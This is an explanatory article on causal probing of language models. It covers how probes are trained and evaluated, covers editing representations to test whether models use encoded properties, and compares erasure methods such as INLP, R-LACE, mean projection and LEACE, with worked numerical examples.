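# Causal probing of language models: training probes, editing representations and measuring the change in behaviour

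## What does causal probing test that an ordinary probe cannot?

Language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text to predict missing or upcoming words. Causal probing is a family of methods for studying these models. A researcher picks a piece of information that a small classifier can read from the model's internal activations, edits the activations to remove or change that information, and checks whether the model's predictions change as well. The methods grew out of probing, a simpler technique in which the researcher only reads the information.

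### From text to vectors to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Researchers developed much of causal probing on BERT-base, a 2018 model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

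Each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, moves information between tokens: for every token it computes a set of weights over other tokens and mixes their vectors accordingly. When the model has to predict a verb, as Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, the verb's subject may get a high weight even if it stands far back in the sentence. The second part, a small network called an MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a running sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

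hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l, and h′ₗ for the vectors after that layer's attention part has added its output. The vector for one token at one layer is a *representation*; many papers call it an embedding or a hidden state. The whole computation from text to output is a *forward pass*.

The model's last step turns a representation into a prediction. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula, logits = W·h + b, where h is the last layer's representation, W has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and b is a list of constants. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. A choice between two words depends only on the *logit difference*, which is one word's logit minus the other's.

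BERT predicts hidden words in a text, unlike chat models, which predict the next token from the vector of the last one. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where [MASK] marks the hidden word, and compare the probabilities that BERT gives to "locks" and "lock". "Locks" is correct because the subject is the singular "boy", even though the plural "keys" is next to the gap. The [MASK] token has no grammatical number of its own, so if its representation contains the subject's number, attention must have brought that information from other words.

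### Five steps

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from a representation, while the model stays frozen. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe for parts of speech, which should predict determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun from the vectors for "The cat meows for dinner". Causal probing starts with such a probe and adds further steps. For the sentence about the boy, the procedure is as follows.

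1. **Choose a property.** It needs definite values. Here it is the number of the subject, which is singular or plural.
2. **Train a probe.** Run BERT on many sentences, save the [MASK] representation from one layer each time, label it with the number of the subject, and fit the classifier. Given the sentence about the boy, the probe should now predict "singular".
3. **Edit the representation.** Use what the probe has learned to change the [MASK] vector until it encodes "plural".
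4. **Complete the forward pass.** Put the edited vector in place of the original and let the remaining layers compute from there as they normally would.
5. **Compare the outputs.** Take the logit difference between "locks" and "lock" with the original vector and again with the edited one.

Steps 3 and 4 together make up an *intervention*. If BERT uses the subject's number at that layer, the intervention should push it towards "lock". That verb is ungrammatical in the sentence as written but would be correct if the sentence were about boys. This prediction is specific, so a general drop in the quality of BERT's guesses would not fulfil it.

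A simpler experiment would be to replace "boy" with "boys" in the text. This would show that the model responds to the subject's number, but not which representations carry that information, because the change would affect every layer. An edit at one layer leaves the text and all earlier computation unchanged.

Papers on causal probing write the edit in step 3 as do(Z = plural), or in general do(Z = z′), where Z is the property and z′ is a value other than the original one. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. The two can differ widely. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the correlation between a country's chocolate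 consumption and its Nobel prizes per head. High chocolate consumption is a reason to expect more prizes, but making people eat more chocolate would not increase the number of prizes. The review adopts the definition that X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value gives a different distribution of Y than setting it to some other value.

In causal probing, X is the property as a representation encodes it, and Y is the model's output. Canby and colleagues, who write the property as Z, distinguish two kinds of edit. A *counterfactual intervention*, do(Z = z′), makes the representation encode a different value. A *removal intervention*, do(Z = 0), is meant to leave no trace of the property, so the zero means that no value is encoded. In both cases the notation describes the intended result. Pearl's operator sets one variable and changes nothing else directly, whereas an edit to a 768-dimensional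 vector may change the subject's grammatical number only in part, or may also disturb what else the vector encodes about "keys".

### Decodable and used

A property is *decodable* from a representation if a probe can predict it better than chance. It is *used* if its encoding in the representation affects the model's output. An ordinary probe tests only whether a property is decodable.

A vector can encode information that the model does not use in a prediction, as an invented example with three components instead of 768 shows. Suppose that in the last layer the first and second components of the [MASK] vector are both +1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural, while the third encodes something unrelated and equals 0.4. Suppose also that the row of W for "locks" minus the row for "lock" is (3, 0, 0.5), and that the constants cancel. The logit difference is then three times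 the first component plus half the third, so the second component has no effect on it.

| [MASK] vector | Number according to component 1 | Number according to component 2 | Logit difference, "locks" minus "lock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 1, 0.4) | singular | singular | 3.2 |
| Second component flipped: (1, −1, 0.4) | singular | plural | 3.2 |
| First component flipped: (−1, 1, 0.4) | plural | singular | −2.8 |

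With the original vector, "locks" is about 25 times as probable as "lock". A probe that looks only at the first component and one that looks only at the second both predict the subject's number perfectly, so their accuracy doesn't show which component the model uses. Editing the vector does show this, because flipping the first component makes "lock" about 16 times as probable as "locks", while flipping the second doesn't change the output. Someone who had edited only the second component might conclude from the null result that the model ignores the subject's number, when it uses the number through the first component.

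The same thing happens in lower layers whenever no later attention or MLP part responds to a component. Each layer adds to the vector and need not remove what earlier layers added, so the component can stay in the running sum through later layers. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information from earlier processing.

Real networks can carry information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the answers. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For one type of network the probe reached 82.8%, against 82.9% for the same network trained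 on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors with which the networks started. With random starting vectors the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly the same for both versions. In a further test, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of artificial training strings, where it had no bearing on the task, and a probe still detected the letter well above chance.

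These were small networks from before the transformer, each trained for one narrow task. A model that predicts words in general text needs tense some of the time, so the experiment shows that a probe can decode information that is useless for the task, but not how often this happens in language models.

Recent work finds a related gap between what a probe can recover from a language model and what the model outputs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at trials on which a model gave a wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate, from the last layer, where only the conversion to logits remains. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a probe that is right about 97% of the time on yes/no questions about cause and effect, while the model's own answers, computed from the same hidden state, are right about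 half the time. The wrong answers typically follow common sense against the evidence given. These results are strong evidence that information can be decodable without determining the output. They are weaker evidence that the model computes the correct answer but does not use it, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may combine cues that the model never combines. Neither comparison involves editing the representation, so neither can show what the output would have been with a different one.

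### From diagnostic classifiers to interventions

The probes in this line of work go back to *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), which studied small networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. Some were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a running state forward. Hupkes and colleagues proposed several hypotheses about how such a network might reach its answer and derived from each one what the running state should contain at every step. They then trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to check whether the state contained it.

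A year later, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used diagnostic classifiers to change a language model's behaviour. The model was a two-layer LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. Each layer had two running vectors, the hidden activation and the memory cell. The paper tested subject-verb agreement on 41 English sentences with at least three words between the subject and the verb. It also used nine nonsense versions of each sentence, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals so that the model could not rely on meaning. The model gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

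Giulianelli and colleagues first looked for the source of the errors by training probes to predict the number of the main verb from the model's state at each word. For the upper layer's memory cell, the probe was right 91% of the time on average in sentences where the model went on to favour the correct verb, and 65% of the time where it did not. Separate probes for each word position suggested that the errors began early, because in the failed sentences the number was already harder to decode at the subject and the word after it, before any misleading noun had appeared.

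Up to this point the evidence was correlational, since something else about the difficult sentences might have upset both the probe and the verb. So the researchers intervened. They let the model read as far as the subject, stopped it, and had the probe predict the number. They measured the error between this prediction and the correct number, computed the gradient of the error (the direction in which changing the activations would increase it fastest), and took one step the other way:

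new activations = old activations − 0.5 × gradient

They did this for the hidden activation and the memory cell in both layers, then let the model read the rest of the sentence without further edits. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited model slightly favoured the wrong form, with a score of −5.70 for "suggest" and −5.75 for "suggests" (higher is better). After the edit, it favoured the correct form, with −6.44 for "suggest" and −5.69 for "suggests". The scores of the other words barely changed. Several words later, probes still found the grammatical number easier to decode than without the edit, even in parts of the network that the researchers had not edited.

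The edit supplied the correct answer, so the higher accuracy does not measure what the model can do unaided. But the improvement is hard to explain unless the activations the probe picked out affect the choice of verb, since random damage to the network's state would be unlikely to improve its grammar. It is less certain that the edit changed only number. The researchers checked that the model's word predictions stayed broadly normal, but they did not test whether the edit altered other specific properties.

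Over the next three years, researchers turned this idea into general methods and applied them to BERT. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed a property from the representation and measured how much this harmed word prediction. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) set a property to a chosen value. The property was whether a masked verb lies inside or outside a relative clause, which determines the noun it must agree with. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the masked verb lies outside the clause, so it must agree with "skater", not "officers". Every layer of BERT encoded this information, but only edits to the middle layers shifted the choice of verb in the way that English grammar predicts.

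## How is a probe trained, and what does its accuracy show?

Causal probing builds its edits from a trained probe, so a flaw in the probe carries over to the edit. In the example of the subject's number, the training data are pairs of a [MASK] representation h and a label z, which is 1 for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one. The training sentences should include some in which the noun next to [MASK] differs in number from the subject. Otherwise, a probe could score perfectly by detecting that noun's number instead of the subject's.

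### Fitting the classifier

A researcher also has to choose a token and a layer. The last token of the text is a common choice in models that predict the next token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probed three models for truthfulness and sentiment at this token, using a layer a little under halfway through each model. They fixed the layer in advance. Picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the result, since the best of dozens of scores is partly luck. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, discarded one of their older experiments for this reason.

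Test data can also be too similar to the training data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They copied the representation of each generated token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict whether the copy would make that answer correct. Representations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, so the researchers split the data by question into five parts and tested each probe only on questions it had not been trained on.

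Only 17% of the copies succeeded for LLaMA and 28% for Qwen, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right most of the time. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained on equal numbers of successes and failures. They reported the AUROC instead of accuracy, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and their probes averaged 0.84 and 0.80.

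These probes used logistic regression, which multiplies each component of the representation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training searches for the weight vector w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part keeps the weights small, which matters when there are fewer examples than components, because many different weight vectors may then fit the training data perfectly. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values of α and chose among them without using the test questions.

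A linear probe can also come straight from averages. If μ₁ is the mean representation of the singular examples and μ₀ that of the plural ones, the *difference between class means* is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

The score of a representation is Δμ·h, and a cut-off between the two classes' average scores turns it into a prediction. This method ignores how widely the examples of one class spread in each direction. The Fisher discriminant takes the spread into account:

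w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix within a class, averaged over the two classes. Its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. If both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction. With fewer examples than components, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker first add a multiple of the identity matrix to it.

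A small neural network can pick up properties that no weighted sum reveals, such as whether two components have the same sign. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used networks of the form

softmax(W₂ · max(0, W₁h))

W₁ maps the representation to a hidden layer, negative values become zero, and W₂ produces one score per label. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with a language model's logits. Davies and Khakzar argue that linear probes suit the last layer of a classifier, which has to make the answer readable by a linear map, but that earlier layers may encode properties in other ways. They also note that a more flexible probe has more scope to learn the task by itself.

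### Scoring well for the wrong reason

Many English words have the same part of speech almost wherever they occur. A probe for parts of speech can therefore do well by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in all sentences, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. The *control-task gap* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity, but that word has a different meaning in work on interventions.

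The representations came from the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model, and the sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with grammatical labels.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Control-task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

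The large network predicts random tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The linear probe is nearly as accurate and has much less capacity to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random components during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably widen the gap between accuracy on real and random tags.

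Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but the gap was larger, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes use it. If so, the gap depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a probe has to recover the word from the representation before it can look up the random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that random tags rule out any contribution from the representation. Other researchers keep the real labels and randomise the representations. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two kinds of control are equivalent.

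Probes can use shortcuts other than word identity. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, copies of earlier tokens succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed. As a control, they shuffled the labels among tokens at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual representations. Probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of only 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen, so position explains little of the original result. The control does not rule out other shortcuts, including properties that tend to occur together with the target.

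### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should prefer weak probes. They defined probing as the estimation of mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows R. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. But a probe's expected log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, cannot be lower. Therefore

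I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − log loss of the probe

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, but never above it. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, and asking whether a probe "just learned the task" makes no sense, because a probe can extract only information that is already in the representation.

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so together they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, the vectors don't contain less either, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. A perfect probe would therefore teach us only about the language, not about BERT.

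Pimentel and colleagues also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, which probes reduced to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on the grammatical relation between two words in all of them, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so with perfect probes BERT would do at least as well as fastText in every language. The part-of-speech results therefore show that even large probes are far from perfect.

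The argument is valid, but it makes the presence of information in a representation almost trivial. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a language model that learns to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. The model is formally a probe of that encoder, though much of its skill at writing captions comes from the model itself. A useful representation differs from the raw sentence in how easily a probe can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this ease of extraction but offer no measure of it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring it by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, including the bits needed to describe or train the probe.

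### What the model learned and what the probe learned

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, separated the two contributions in a setting where they knew exactly how the text was produced. They generated a million programs that steer a robot through an 8×8 grid with five actions: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text contained the starting grid, the final grid and the six to ten actions that led from one to the other, but not the grids in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on these texts until it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

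The probes were trained to predict these hidden intermediate states from the model's activations: the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock. High accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the model tracks these states, because the activations also carry information about the starting grid and the actions, and a probe trained on 500,000 samples might learn to execute the programs itself.

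To control for this, Jin and Rinard imagined a world with different rules, in which "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move and "move" means turn right. They worked out where the robot would have been under these rules and trained new probes to predict that from the same activations. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe for the states of world B on a model trained in world A, with M for the real world and M′ for the altered one. The model's contribution is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), but the second term would require training another model. If acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), then

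acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) ≤ acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Computing the left side requires only a second probe, and its value is never larger than the model's contribution. Jin and Rinard argue that the condition holds by symmetry, because exchanging the meanings of the actions doesn't make either world harder to learn.

| States probed | Hidden layers in probe | Accuracy, real rules | Lead over altered rules |
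|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 actions | 1 | about 48% | about 12 points |
| After 6–10 actions | 2 | about 51% | about 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | 1 | about 52% | about 4 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | 2 | about 58% | about 7 points |

The lead was positive for every type of probe, including linear ones, so the model had learned something about the hidden states. But the probes reached roughly 36% to 51% accuracy for rules the model had never encountered. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing or from overlap between the two worlds, and some comes from the probe's own learning. Ranking the settings by raw accuracy would also have put them in the wrong order, because the model contributed least where accuracy was highest.

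The result depends on the choice of altered rules. When Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right turns, the lead was around zero. They attribute this to the similarity of the labels, since the robot's path under the swapped rules is mostly a mirror image of the real one, and they do not count such a null result against the model. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary language because it requires a world with different rules that would have produced different text, and it is unclear, for instance, what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

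### Reading direction and encoding direction

Even if a property is easy to decode, the probe's weights may not show where the representation encodes it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem for brain recordings, and the mathematics is the same for language models. Suppose that a representation has two components:

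x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

In this example, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the property and n varies independently of it. The readout x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, and its weight vector is w = (1, −1). The second component contains no information about s, but it gets a weight because subtracting it removes n from x₁. If s increases by 1 and n stays the same, the representation moves by a = (1, 0). The vector w is the *reading direction* and a is the *encoding direction*. In another example from the same paper, two classes differ only in the first component, yet the best linear classifier gives the second component twice as much weight.

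The distinction between the encoding direction and the reading direction matters when someone edits the representation. Let s = 1 and n = 3, so that x = (4, 3), and suppose the edit should change s to −1. Moving along the encoding direction gives (2, 3), the correct representation of s = −1 and n = 3. Moving along the reading direction until the readout is −1 gives (3, 4). The probe's output is −1 in both cases, but the second edit also changes n from 3 to 4. With a logistic-regression probe, the gradient of the error with respect to h is (p − z)w, so a gradient step like the one in *Under the Hood* follows the reading direction.

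It is possible to compute the encoding direction from any linear readout ŝ = w·x. Shift the data so that all means are zero, and write x = aŝ + ε, where ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Now multiply both sides by ŝ and average over the data. The term with ε disappears. The left side becomes Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of x, and the right side becomes a times the variance of ŝ. This gives

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

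In the example, let v be the variance of s and u the variance of n. The rows of Σₓ are then (v + u, u) and (u, u). Multiplying Σₓ by (1, −1) gives (v, 0), and dividing by v gives (1, 0), as expected.

For the Fisher discriminant, the encoding direction is the difference between the class means, Δμ. The covariance of all the data together is Σ + cΔμΔμᵀ, where c is the product of the two classes' shares of the data. Multiplying this by w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives (1 + cΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ, which is Δμ times a number.

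Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar result for logistic regression. Across 150 probes, the encoding direction and the difference between class means had a median cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine between the probe's weights and the encoding direction was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. The weights also changed more when the researchers trained the probe on different questions.

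These results favour class means as a starting point for edits, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for changing behaviour. But the difference between the class means, Δμ, includes everything that differs on average between the two classes, not just the target property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses "encoding probes", which predict the representation from the properties instead of the other way round.

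### A correct probe and a wrong answer

A probe can be right when the model is wrong, as in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. One possible explanation is that the model had the answer but lost it before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this idea with prompts that paired each of several names with a task, added distracting text and then asked for the task paired with one of the names. With six pairs, the final version of Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model, answered correctly 61.0% of the time. On the trials the model got wrong, a probe still recovered the correct task in 95.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six.

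Their counterexample shows why this does not prove that information was lost. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the last representation is R = Z, and the logits for the two answers are S = (0, Z − 2).

| Correct answer Z | Logits for 0 and 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe that reads R gives the correct answer in all of these cases. Yet the logits still contain all the information about Z, because the second logit is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. Adding 1.5 to it would make every answer correct.

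In terms of entropy, with Ẑ for the model's answer,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The information lost between the representation and the logits is the amount in the representation minus the amount in the logits. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the gap between the representation and the final answer, so it cannot show whether the loss occurred before the logits or only in choosing the highest one.

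Ravulapalli and Chadha then trained one decoder on the final representation and another on the logits of the 25 possible tasks, and tested both on prompts with new wording. On 193 errors by the final model, the decoders' log losses differed by 0.007, in favour of the logits, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. This gives no sign that information was lost between the representation and the logits, but the test was weak because the decoders had just 20 training examples per task and were right on only 14.0% (representation) and 18.1% (logits) of these errors.

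Editing the representation gave clearer evidence that the probe had found something relevant to the output. In a separate set of 400 trials, whenever the model's answer differed from the one the probe decoded, the researchers shifted the representation from the model's answer towards the probe's. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. The edits corrected 174 of the 271 trials that the model had got wrong, while shifts of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. The direction of the shift therefore matters, although the unedited model may reach its answers in another way.

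## How is a property removed from a representation?

The simplest removal intervention deletes the one direction that a linear probe reads. Take a representation with two components, h = (3, 1), and a probe with the weight vector w = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the constant b = 0. The probe's score is

w·h = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3

so it predicts "singular" with a probability of σ(3), or about 95%. Now subtract three times w from h:

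h′ = h − (w·h)w = (3, 1) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8)

The score of h′ is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the probe gives "singular" and "plural" 50% each. The formula is an *orthogonal projection*, meaning it moves every vector to the nearest point where the score is zero. The points with a score of zero form the probe's *nullspace*.

So far only this one probe has failed. The edited vectors still differ along the direction (0.6, −0.8), and a new probe may detect the property there.

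### Repeating the projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with this by training the new probe and deleting its direction too. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the current representations.
2. Project all representations onto the probe's nullspace.
3. Repeat until a new linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

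If the property has two values, each round deletes one direction. Every new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection that deletes all these directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on GloVe word vectors, which do not depend on the sentence. They used 7,500 words that lean towards "he", 7,500 that lean towards "she" and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

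The two-component example from the previous section shows why INLP can need so many rounds. There, x = (s + n, n), where s is the property and n is unrelated to it. The reading direction is (1, −1). Projecting it away turns (4, 3), where s = 1 and n = 3, into (3.5, 3.5), and turns (2, 3), where s = −1 and n = 3, into (2.5, 2.5). The first probe can no longer separate the two inputs, but s still shifts both components, so a second probe can do better than chance. Deleting the second probe's direction leaves (0, 0) for every input, so INLP has removed n as well as s.

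### Deleting the difference between class means

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the smallest deletion that defeats every linear probe. They set up a game between a probe with weights θ, which tries to make its loss small, and a projection P, which may delete k directions and tries to make that loss large:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(zᵢ, θ·Phᵢ)

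If the probe is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution with k = 1. The direction to delete is the covariance between the representation and the property. For a property with two values, this is parallel to the difference between the class means, Δμ. In the example it is the encoding direction (1, 0), and deleting it leaves (0, n), which contains no information about s. INLP starts with the reading direction instead, so it may delete more than necessary.

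Logistic regression has no such formula. A gradient search over projections is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) therefore allows all such averages during the search, and alternates between improving the probe and improving the projection P.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They took BERT's last-layer representation of a special token at the start of each text, compressed it to 300 components and edited it. Then they retrained a linear classifier to predict profession.

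| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Removing one well-chosen direction was therefore enough, and removing INLP's 100 directions lowered accuracy on profession by about seven points. *Null It Out* had taken the many rounds as a sign that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The R-LACE result suggests that the number of directions is due more to INLP than to BERT.

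*Mean projection* skips the search and deletes Δμ directly:

h′ = h − [(Δμ·h) / (Δμ·Δμ)] Δμ

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares a single mean projection, which deletes the direction between two class means, with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. Linear classifiers did about equally badly after both, but the single projection changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. For a property with more than two values, mean projection deletes one direction per value, from the mean of all other examples to the mean of that class. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) points out that a few extreme vectors can pull a class mean away from most of its class, and the edit then deletes the wrong direction.

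### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

*LEACE* (2023) supplied the theory behind these results. A representation *linearly guards* a property if no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best probe that always gives the same output, for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. The paper proves that a representation linearly guards a property exactly when every class of the property has the same mean representation.

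If all classes have the same mean vector, no linear probe can do better than a constant output. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if every example had the class's average score. With a linear probe, that average score is the score of the class's mean vector, so it is the same for every class when the means are equal. A constant output equal to that score therefore does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if two class means differ, the loss at the best constant output has a nonzero gradient with respect to the probe's weights, so some linear probe does better.

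The theorem applies to loss but not to accuracy. Suppose one class has the scores −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the score a weight of zero, but a cut-off at zero can still classify four of the six examples correctly.

Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the average of ‖r(h) − h‖², where r(h) is the edited vector. The comparison covers all edits that multiply h by a matrix and add a constant. The same edit also wins if some components, or combinations of components, count more than others in the distance. For a property with two values, the formula comes to

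r(h) = h − [Δμᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ (h − μ) / (Δμᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ Δμ)] Δμ

Here μ is the mean and Σₕ the covariance matrix of all the representations. The fraction measures the property along the reading direction, and the edit moves h by that amount along the encoding direction. If the property has more than two values, LEACE rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the property, and undoes the rescaling.

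The example shows the difference between the methods, with n = 3 and the overall means of s and n equal to zero:

| Edit | s = 1 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |
| INLP, one round | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

Mean projection and LEACE both remove s completely. But mean projection also deletes n from the first component, which would matter if a later layer read n from there.

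LEACE needs at most one direction fewer than the property has values. With 18 parts of speech in BERT, *LEACE* reports 17 directions, against 360 for 20 rounds of INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran all three methods on BERT for three grammatical properties and then trained new linear probes:

| | Grammatical relation (41 values) | Fine part of speech (45 values) | Coarse part of speech (12 values) |
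|---|---|---|---|
| Projections, INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Projections, mean projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Probe accuracy before the edit | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| After INLP | 9.7% | 10.8% | 33.9% |
| After mean projection | 14.3% | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| After LEACE | 14.3% | 16.3% | 25.9% |
| Guessing the most common value | 11.4% | 13.2% | 31.8% |

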